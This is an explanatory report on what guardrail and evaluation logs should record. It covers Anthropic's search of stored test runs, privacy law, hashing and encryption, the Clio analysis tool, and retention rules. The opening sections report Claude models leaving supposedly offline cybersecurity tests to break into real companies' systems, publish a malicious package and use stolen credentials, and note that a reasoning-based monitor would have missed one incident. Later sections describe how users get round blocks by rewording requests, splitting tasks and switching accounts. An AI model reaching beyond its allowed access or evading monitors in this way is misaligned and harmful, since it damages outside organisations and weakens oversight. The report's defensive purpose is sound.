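On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 stored runs of its cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had done something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

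These incidents happened in test runs, not customer conversations. The models had their safety training, but the company had deliberately left off the classifiers and monitoring it uses on released models, to measure what the models could do. The incidents therefore show that such behavior can go unnoticed in records that carry no block or flag, but they don't show that a live guardrail failed.

In each test, Claude had to find a secret hidden on another machine. Claude was told the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a configuration mistake at the testing partner, Irregular, had left it connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an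 hour, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

Anthropic began the search on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the time it published its report had not noticed the intrusions. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, observed that the party that caused the harm also held the main evidence, and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. "Logs no one queries are archaeology," the firm wrote. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen welcomed the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

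Anthropic later said it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating a rate but can easily miss a handful of cases. A random sample of 10,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 36% chance of including any of the six.

In September, Anthropic reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. One of them showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems in January 2026, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The company found these transcripts only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. The stored instructions did not help identify the affected runs because they described the tests as having no internet access. A field listing each machine's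 network connections would have been far more useful.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

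Anthropic also used the stored runs to test newer safeguards against real failures. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents from the July report. But a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Without the transcript, the company might have had no reason to suspect this weakness.

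Keeping hundreds of millions of transcripts takes a lot of storage, and some of these runs lasted more than a day. It would also harm privacy much more in a public service, where each transcript is somebody's conversation. A service could instead keep the scores of all its allowed traffic and the text of a small random sample. It could then estimate how many harmful requests the guardrail misses, but probably couldn't find six runs among 141,006.

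## How can records show that someone keeps trying to get round a block?

Evasion shows up in one person's requests, sometimes spread over several accounts, rather than in averages over all users, as drift does. A reviewer usually has to read the records to see it.

One block is weak evidence of bad intent. About 85% of blocks in the March figures above were false positives, so any one blocked request was probably harmless. Single allowed requests are ambiguous too. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted, describes a Russian procurement manager who was sourcing goods for defence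 customers. Each of the manager's requests for price quotes and supplier lists looked mundane.

### Six records with no alarming score

Suppose that a writing assistant screens requests with a fraud classifier and blocks those that score 0.80 or more. One afternoon it stores these records:

| Record | Time | Account | Session, turn | Score | Action | Similarity to record 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
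| 1 | 14:02 | acct-61 | ses-a, 1 | 0.83 | Blocked | n/a |
| 2 | 14:03 | acct-61 | ses-a, 2 | 0.81 | Blocked | 0.95 |
| 3 | 14:05 | acct-61 | ses-b, 1 | 0.82 | Blocked | 0.91 |
| 4 | 14:41 | acct-88 | ses-c, 1 | 0.81 | Blocked | 0.93 |
| 5 | 14:42 | acct-88 | ses-c, 2 | 0.74 | Allowed | 0.90 |
| 6 | 14:44 | acct-88 | ses-c, 3 | 0.12 | Allowed | 0.31 |

Someone who reads these records one at a time sees four borderline blocks, none with a higher score than the pharmacist's harmless question, and two requests that passed. The account file shows that acct-88 was three minutes old at 14:41 and uses the same payment card as acct-61. Read in order and together with the account file, the records suggest that one person asked for nearly the same thing five times in 40 minutes, got it on the fifth try and then used it.

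The stored text shows that the first five requests are for a text message that appears to come from a bank, and that the sixth asks the assistant to address it to 300 people on a pasted list. The sixth scored only 0.12 because this classifier reads one turn at a time, and merging names into a template is, on its own, ordinary office work.

Records can show that someone succeeded after repeated blocks only if the company logs allowed and blocked requests under the same account identifier. The identifier can be a code instead of the user's name, but it has to stay the same for months. If the company changed the codes every day to protect privacy, it couldn't link a user's attempts at the same task from one weekend to the next. Session and turn numbers show the order of the requests. Gaps of a minute or two between requests suggest a person rewording by hand, while identical two-second gaps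 suggest software that resends anything that fails.

The record of the next allowed request should also show how the model responded. If the model refused, the person hasn't got round the safeguards yet, but people sometimes get past a refusal with more prompting. Anthropic reports that Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a user linked to China's security services, but after further prompting wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

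Some people divide a task into parts that look unrelated, so they never repeat a request. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in Yemen developing guided rockets split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. In another, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the same person broke the work into smaller sessions. Similarity scores help little here because the parts differ. A reviewer needs all of the account's sessions in order, with at least a short summary of each.

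### Recognising a reworded request

An exact hash can't connect record 1 to record 5, because adding even a comma to a text changes its hash completely. Similarity fingerprinting gives similar texts similar fingerprints, and software can measure how close two fingerprints are.

The simplest similarity measure counts shared words. Suppose the pharmacist asks "how much acetaminophen is toxic for a 50 kg adult" and then changes 50 to 60. The two versions share 9 of the 11 different words they contain, for a similarity of 0.82. "What dose of paracetamol would harm a 50 kg adult" asks the same thing as the original but shares only 4 of 16 words with it, for a similarity of 0.25. A service can make this comparison without keeping the words. A method called MinHash runs every word through, say, 128 different hash functions and stores the smallest result from each. The share of those 128 numbers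 that match between two texts estimates their word overlap.

Embeddings cope much better with paraphrase, because a model trained on a great deal of text gives "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" similar numbers. Software usually compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

```
similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)
```

The similarity score is close to 1 when the texts are about the same thing. The method's weakness is that a high score shows that someone stayed on a subject, but not what they wanted from it. For example, a request to write a fake bank message and a request for help recognising one may be very similar by this measure.

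The record should name the embedding model and its version, since embeddings from different models can't be compared. If the company changes models and has deleted the text, it can't link new requests to old ones. Embeddings can also reveal a good deal about the text they came from, so keeping them in place of the text reduces the privacy problem but doesn't remove it.

### Linking one account to another

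Only the payment card links records 3 and 4. A company can link accounts this way without storing card numbers in its logs, by storing a hash of each number computed with a secret key. The same card then produces the same hash on both accounts. If the hash were computed without a secret key, anyone who obtained the log could try every possible card number until one matched. Accounts can also be linked by device, sign-up email address and network address.

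These links vary a lot in strength. A network address may cover a whole hospital, and a card may belong to an employer or a parent. The field should state the type of link and the date, for example "same card, 6 October". A reviewer who sees only "linked" can't tell whether the link is a shared card or a shared network address.

Even a correct link between accounts does not show that each one was misused. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was building software for attack drones, and eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, the company banned every account it could link to the people involved. That is defensible if the team controlled all nine, but under the same policy a stranger wrongly linked to the team would lose their account.

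Many people may also use the same account. One account that produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, turned out to belong to a reseller relaying requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A reviewer who assumed the account had one user would have mixed a virologist's requests with those of the other customers.

Stolen access causes the most serious mistakes. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's API keys, the codes that give a program access to a model, so the account identifiers pointed to the victims. The problem seems to be common, as *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has also found attackers stealing access to paid AI services. A sudden change in an account's subject matter, language or network address may mean its owner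 needs a warning and a new key rather than a ban.

### How providers say they found misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. The case reports suggest that outsiders matter a lot. Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign of fake grassroots posts after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Meta with the lead to a Chinese operation that posted on both sides of American political arguments.

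The most useful signals in the records are often signs of routine. One operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news, but a program requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts every time. Anthropic has since built detection around the operation's habits, because it expects the operator to return under new accounts. OpenAI describes a group of Korean-language accounts that were active in the same narrow time windows, each working on a single technical job. In another case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

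Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts about software flaws. It also recommends that providers analyse network data from services that pool many accounts behind one connection.

An account identifier is least useful when someone keeps switching accounts, as in a case that OpenAI calls ScopeCreep. A Russian-speaking malware developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account, so no account had a history to examine. OpenAI says that its large-scale detection of cyber abuse found the activity anyway, but doesn't explain how. The code may have linked the accounts, since each conversation continued work on the same program.

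The number of accounts involved ranges from one to tens of thousands. The largest figures come from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might look like a busy programmer's usage. In a later campaign, the Chinese company Zhipu went through 273 accounts in ten days. OpenAI often gives no number. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the accounts behind a campaign against American data centres as a "cluster". Google's report doesn't give the number of accounts the company disabled.

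How long detection took is harder to establish, because the reports seldom give both the date of the first misuse and the date of the ban. Anthropic's fullest timeline begins in May 2026, when its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but the research was to take place at a military institute, so staff investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company banned the associated accounts that month. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI fared much worse in the Tumbler Ridge case, where it found the second account only after the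 shooter's name became public.

The chikungunya case also shows why one company's records may not reveal whether someone eventually got round a block. The platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so any success was logged at a different company from the block. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected laboratories, which is probably the only way to join such records.

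### How many alarms would be false?

Many harmless users produce the same pattern as the six records. The pharmacist might have reworded the question until it went through. A journalist may be testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and a safety researcher may do so hundreds of times a day. Some users assume a block is a glitch and try again. Coding agents that look for another route after a blocked action also produce the pattern, without a person deciding to retry.

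Suppose a service has a million accounts, and in a given month 100 of them belong to people who are deliberately trying to get round a block. The company sets an alarm for any account with three similar blocked requests in an hour followed by an allowed one. The rule picks up 80% of the evaders and 0.5% of everyone else:

| | Evaders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Share that set off the alarm | 80% | 0.5% |
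| Alarms | 80 | about 5,000 |

Only 80 of about 5,080 alarms, or 1.6%, are correct. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take over 400 hours a month.

The 0.5% figure for three false positives in a row allows for the fact that the errors aren't independent. A question that scores 0.83 by mistake will probably score about the same after a small change in wording, so a user who is wrongly blocked once is likely to be wrongly blocked again. If the errors were independent and the guardrail wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless requests, the chance of three in a row would be 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005, or one in eight million.

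Adding a second condition raises the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose the company reviews an alarm only if a new account with the same card or device appeared within a day, and that this is true of half the evaders and 1% of the others. That leaves 40 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 44% are correct. But 60 of the 100 evaders now escape review. The 1% may be too low, because colleagues who share a company card may also ask the same question that the guardrail keeps blocking.

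### From an alarm to a ban

Even if 44% of flagged accounts belong to guilty users, banning them all automatically would punish more innocent people than guilty ones. Repeated attempts to get round a block are a good reason for a person to read the conversations. A single very serious request can also justify that, as the chikungunya application did. Banning an account requires evidence about what the user wanted and who they were.

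In the six-record case, the reviewer would read the message and the list. If the message sends strangers to a web page that isn't the bank's, the case for a ban is strong. If the names are the bank's own employees and the user works on its security team, the request is part of a training exercise. The reviewer should then dismiss the alarm and record why, so that next quarter's exercise doesn't trigger another review.

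An identity check is one step between review and a ban. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This gives a wrongly suspected user a way to keep the account, but a journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to hand over a passport. The record should therefore distinguish "failed to verify" from "found to be misusing the service".

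When an account is flagged under one rule but banned under a simpler one, the log should likewise record the rule used for the ban. Anthropic banned two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, and it says it does "not assert that they intended harm" when discussing the scientists in its biology cases. If the log listed those bans under biological weapons, a later reader would mistake a suspicion for a finding.

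When a ban depends on a link between accounts, such as a shared payment card, the record should identify that link. If an appeal shows that the card belonged to an employer, staff can then find every other ban that relied on it.

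## How much of the user's text should be kept?

An investigator can count retries and link accounts without reading the user's text. But only the text could show whether a request came from the pharmacist or someone in danger, or from a fraudster or a security team running an exercise. The text is also what the user would least want a stranger to read. Guardrails increase the privacy risk because they select conversations by subject. A store of flagged text consists largely of people's health, sex lives and suspected crimes, whereas a general chat log mixes such material with recipes and homework.

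Ezell and colleagues would keep the whole exchange for investigators by default and put redacted versions in incident reports. Privacy law's default is to keep only as much text as a stated purpose requires. The two approaches differ mainly on whether a company can know in advance which conversations it will need. Anthropic's July 2026 search of unflagged test runs supports keeping whole exchanges. But on a public service, nobody will need most conversations, and thieves, courts and the company's future owners could get hold of each one for as long as it exists.

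### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. This rule, called data minimisation, doesn't always mean keeping the shortest record. If the purpose is to investigate complaints about blocks, a score without any of the user's text may be inadequate, while the user's entire history is more than investigators need.

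Stricter rules cover special categories of data, which include health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A company's legitimate interest in safety may be enough to justify keeping a record of ordinary personal data, but for special categories the company also needs a ground from a short list, such as explicit consent, a legal claim, or a substantial public interest set out in law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that these rules extend to information from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. A "self-harm" label on an account may therefore count as health data even after the company has deleted the text. Companies may process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a specific law allows it. British law expressly includes alleged offences in this rule, so it could cover a fraud flag.

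Users can also ask the company for a copy of their data, which would normally include the category and score. They can ask the company to erase their data too, but it may refuse to erase what it needs for a legal claim. It may also withhold parts of a copy to protect someone else, such as a patient the user described.

None of these duties apply to anonymous data, so companies have an incentive to call a stripped-down log anonymous. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a draft test for anonymity in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The test is whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to information about the same person elsewhere, or infer something specific about them. Data that passes all three parts of the test is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The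 risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, and the same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another.

Suppose a hospital in Dublin buys the drug-information assistant. The company that runs it sees only "user-27", and only the hospital knows who that is. If the company processes the data on the hospital's behalf, the record still isn't anonymous for the company under the draft, because the hospital's knowledge counts for both of them. A company acting for its own purposes would also struggle to call the record anonymous. The EDPB considers people identified once someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without a name, and guardrail records exist largely so that a company can warn or ban particular users.

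These rules may still change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October. EU negotiators were also discussing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026). The board's guidelines on pseudonyms, such as "user-27", were still a consultation version in February, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026).

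### The pharmacist's record at three levels of detail

Suppose that the pharmacist named the patient when asking about the antidote, before the question that the guardrail blocked. The company could store the exchange in any of these forms:

| | Category and score only | Redacted text | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier question | Not kept | "acetylcysteine dose for [NAME], 50 kg" | "acetylcysteine dose for Ana Ruiz, 50 kg" |
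| Blocked question | Not kept | "how much acetaminophen is toxic for a 50 kg adult" | Same |
| Decision | Self-harm, 0.83, threshold 0.80, blocked | Same | Same |
| Evidence that the block was wrong | None | The earlier question | The earlier question |
| Whom a leak could hurt | The pharmacist | The pharmacist, and the patient if a colleague recognises the case | Both, with the patient named |

The shortest version is enough to count blocks and check that the company applied its own threshold. But it is also the most misleading about the pharmacist, because it links user-27 to self-harm and contains nothing to contradict that. An employer who saw it could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

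Redaction barely hinders the investigator here. The classifier's only input was the blocked question, which contained no name, so the investigator can still rerun the classifier on the same text. A cruder redaction program might also remove drug names and weights, leaving "how much [DRUG] is toxic for [PERSON]". The classifier would probably score that differently, and a reviewer couldn't tell what the pharmacist had asked.

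Redaction does not make the text anonymous either. A colleague who worked that night could identify a 50-kilogram patient with an acetaminophen overdose. The privacy analyst Sydney Saubestre warns that intimate details can identify chatbot users even without their names (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

Redaction sometimes removes the evidence for a decision. In the screenplay case, the reviewer banned the user because the messages named real members of staff. With the names masked, nobody could check whether the intended victims were real or fictional.

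An excerpt around the text that triggered the guardrail works well for long documents. If a user pastes in a 30-page contract and the guardrail reacts to a bank account number, the lines on either side are enough. But a classifier that scores the text as a whole doesn't identify a trigger, so someone would have to guess which passage mattered. An excerpt can also leave out context that explains the flagged text. For example, if a user mentions only at the start of a conversation that they are writing a screenplay, an excerpt around a character's threat later on would omit that.

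### Why a hash of a short prompt protects little

A company could also delete the text and keep only its hash. Nobody can run a hash backwards to recover the text, but an attacker can test guesses, as with the payment cards. Questions to a drug-information assistant are easy to guess:

```
1,000 drugs × 100 body weights × 10 phrasings
    = 1,000,000 likely questions
```

An ordinary laptop can hash a million short texts in about a second. If one of those hashes matches the stored one, the attacker knows exactly what the pharmacist asked. A two-page personal letter is much safer, because nobody could guess its exact wording.

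Adding a random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing it, and storing the salt next to the hash, partly remedies this. The attacker then has to repeat the million guesses for every record. That would take one laptop about 12 days for a million records, but still only a second for a single person's record. The company also can no longer spot identical requests, because each copy has a different hash.

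A keyed hash, which is computed with a secret key like the one for payment cards, works better. Identical texts still match, but only someone with the key can test guesses about what a text said. The company should therefore kethe key in a separate system that computes hashes on request and limits how many it will compute. Reviewers can use a keyed hash to tell that the pharmacist asked the same question twice, but not whether the guardrail should have blocked it.

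### Keeping text that few people can read

If the company needs to keep the user's exact words, it can encrypt them and store the keys in a separate system. Someone who copies the database then gets only scrambled text. This protection fails if the keys are in the same database or if one administrator's password opens both systems.

If each account has its own encryption key, the company can also delete a user's text by destroying that key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. This is useful because the same conversation may exist in several backups that are hard to edit. Unencrypted copies survive, for instance in a debugging tool or a classifier's training data. If an old conversation and a recent one use the same key, the company can't erase only the old one, so it may want to give each account a new key every month.

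To stop a curious employee from reading conversations alone, the company can split a key between two people. The first share is a random string of digits. The second comes from comparing the key with the first share, and has a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match:

```
key              1011
first share      0110
second share     1101
```

Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back the key, but neither share alone can be used to work out any part of it. Real keys are much longer, often 256 digits. A simpler system keeps the key whole and requires a second person to approve each request, though an administrator who can change the software may be able to skip the approval.

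Anyone who asks to open the text should have to name the case and the records needed, and someone from a different team should approve the request. The system also needs an emergency route, because a reviewer who reads about an attack planned for the next morning can't wait overnight for approval. It could let one person open the text alone and require someone else to examine that decision the next day.

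### When the log itself is the danger

LiteLLM's guardrail logging leaked access keys in March 2026. The software held the keys only for use during a request, but the logging code did not strip them out. LiteLLM rated the incident as high severity, listed its duration as "unknown", and told affected customers to replace any exposed keys. A thief with one of those keys could have sent harmful requests in the customer's name. A safer design would log only fields on an approved list, because a filter for known secrets will miss any that its developers didn't anticipate.

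DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the more basic mistake of leaving a database open to anyone on the internet, with no password. It held over a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the database in January 2025, and DeepSeek secured it after they reported it. Encryption would have protected the chats, as long as the decryption keys were not stored in the same database.

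Encryption would do little to protect the users of Character.AI, where people talk to artificial characters. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles among the data the company had collected. State attorneys general say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data ...*.

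Smalley reports that the US Justice Department called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it in July while looking for a buyer. Meanwhile, when users asked, the chatbot told them that their conversations were confidential. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the bankruptcy court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale.

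On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer is not a data buyer, because it will keep the service running and needs the chat histories to do so. Accounts of users under 18 are excluded. A hearing on the sale is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

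Running the service is a better reason to acquire people's conversations than reselling them, but users who trusted the old owner must still rely on one they didn't choose. Any flags and scores attached to their accounts would presumably go with the platform, as would the encryption keys, which the new owner needs to show people their old chats. The company can exclude minors only if it knows which users are minors.

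### Studying conversations in groups

Some questions about guardrails don't require anyone to read an individual conversation. A company may want to know, for example, which kinds of harmless request its classifier tends to flag. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a tool that Anthropic built for such questions:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
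2. Software converts the answers into embeddings and sorts them into groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest of a set number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. The software drops groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

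Analysts using Clio see only groups of conversations, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no groups that revealed private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, they compared how often the classifiers flagged them with how concerning another model rated them. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treated the other model's ratings as correct, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

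Clio's privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses it to enforce its rules. In those runs, the company skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. That is reasonable for finding a spam network, but it means the privacy results from research runs don't apply to enforcement.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research teams design studies with it, each using about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading groups of conversations, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations themselves. Anthropic also withheld groups that described how users had got around its safeguards, the groups someone studying evasion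 would most want to see.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that about 3% of conversations in the original validation did not clearly fit their group's description. Descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm, so Anthropic advises against using them to estimate how common a harm is. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published groups and failed.

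That test covered only attackers working from published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker who also plants chats in the data. They ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public chats. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong.

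Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends mostly on how hard it is to insert very large numbers of chats. Anthropic has itself reported mass distillation through fraudulent accounts, which weakens its case. Still, the experiment used a copy of the system, and the attack's success rate fell as the number of chats grew.

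A stronger protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published result:

```
chance of a result with your conversation
    ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it
```

Here *e* is about 2.718, and the designer chooses ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.1, including your conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The limit holds even if an attacker wrote all the other conversations. Annamalai and colleagues cite a system, Urania, that offers a formal guarantee. Such guarantees require adding random noise, which can hide small groups. Tamkin and colleagues also found them difficult to apply to detailed written summaries.

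A company that uses tools like Clio still has to decide how much text to keep. These tools need the full conversations as input, so the company has to hold those at least until the analysis is finished. They are also poor at finding rare events, and a summary of thousands of conversations isn't enough to settle the pharmacist's complaint.

### Does recording put people off asking for help?

Someone who decides not to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts leaves no record, so a company can't measure this effect from its logs. Evidence from elsewhere suggests the concern is real. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. But reading about terrorism is very different from asking for help, and many people may never think about a chatbot's logs. Reassuring them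 falsely, as Character.AI's chatbot did, would be worse than deterring them, because they might disclose things they would otherwise have kept private.

Companies have good reason to treat fraud flags and self-harm flags differently, because deterring a fraudster is welcome but deterring someone in distress is harmful. They could encrypt the text behind a self-harm flag and let staff open it only if the user complains or someone's life appears to be in danger. The pharmacist would gladly have given permission to open the text. But a user who has died can't give permission, and the family may ask months later what the chatbot said.

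## How long may or must records be kept, and who can demand them?

Several large providers delete ordinary text after about 30 days, so if a family asks six weeks after a death what a chatbot said, the conversation may no longer exist. Usually no law requires providers to keep it longer. Laws that set a minimum retention period cover only certain services or material. The duty to delete personal data applies much more widely, at least in Europe, but sets no fixed deadline. Companies therefore choose most retention periods themselves, until a lawsuit or investigation stops them from deleting relevant records.

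### Duties to keep

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such a system (European Union, 2024). Neither duty applies yet. Both start with Article 12, in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Some online copies of the Act still show the old date of 2 August 2026.

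Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If a provider's logs are stored in a customer's cloud, the provider may not control them, but the customer then has its own duty to keep them, so at least one of the two should still have the log after six months.

Six months is short compared with the time regulators have to impose fines. In its July amendments, the European Union gave its AI Office five years from an infringement to fine the companies it supervises, including those that build a product on their own general-purpose model. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company answers a request for information. A company could therefore lawfully delete a log four and a half years before the Office's deadline to fine it for an infringement recorded there.

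US law is stricter about child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of apparent material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The provider must then preserve the contents of the report for one year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act of 2024. If a guardrail blocks an uploaded image and the company reports it, the company must exempt that image from its usual 30-day deletion.

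Financial institutions may have to keep AI logs for much longer than six months, because Article 19 makes the logs part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Investment firms in the EU must keep communications about client orders for five years, or seven if their regulator asks. US broker-dealers must keep business communications for at least three years. These rules could apply to a guardrail record when it is the only evidence of what a chatbot told a client, such as when the guardrail replaced the chatbot's answer with a warning. They probably don't cover the record of a blocked employee request that is unrelated to the firm's business.

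Health rules apply mainly to the patient's file. In Illinois, where the pharmacist works, hospitals must keep patient records for at least ten years. If the pharmacist had received an answer and copied it into the file, that copy might outlast the assistant company's record by eight or nine years. Federal health privacy rules require hospitals to keep certain compliance documents for six years, but they don't set a retention period for every system log.

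For US government agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* takes a looser approach. Whether an agency's use of an AI platform creates a federal record depends on what happens next, such as whether the agency relies on the material in a decision or circulates it. The guidance applies this test to audit trails as well as to prompts and answers, and lets agencies destroy some AI records as soon as they no longer need them. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the retention rules don't cover AI use for "personal convenience". *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) objects that agencies which fail to create records of their AI use insulate their decisions from oversight. Blocked requests are especially easy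 to lose under this test, because a block produces no answer for the agency to rely on.

### Duties to delete

Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, a company may keep data that identifies someone only for as long as its purpose requires. The company must set a retention period for each purpose and be able to justify it by more than the possibility that someone may want the data one day. It normally has one month to respond to a user's erasure request, or up to three if the request is complex.

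The six-month minimum and the right to erasure each have an exception that can give way to the other. Article 19 sets the six-month minimum unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure when another EU law obliges it to keep the data. A company that receives an erasure request in the second month could therefore find support for either deleting the records or keeping them.

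The company can often avoid the problem because the logs that Article 12 requires don't have to contain the user's words. It can delete the question and keep the time, score, threshold and versions for the full six months. These are still personal data if they include an account code, but the company can explain much more easily why it needs them.

### What the providers keep

The table compares stated retention periods. The entries for Anthropic come from its help pages and its 2025 and 2026 announcements. The entries for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe their developer services as of 2025 and may be out of date.

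| Service | Ordinary traffic | Flagged traffic | Zero-retention traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers | 30 days after deletion; five years if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Not offered |
| Anthropic, businesses | Saved chats until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | No text stored, except for the most capable models |
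| OpenAI, developers | Up to 30 days | Same, or longer if the law requires | No text stored, except images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Google, developers | 55 days | Same | No text stored if the customer also turns off caching and avoids certain features |
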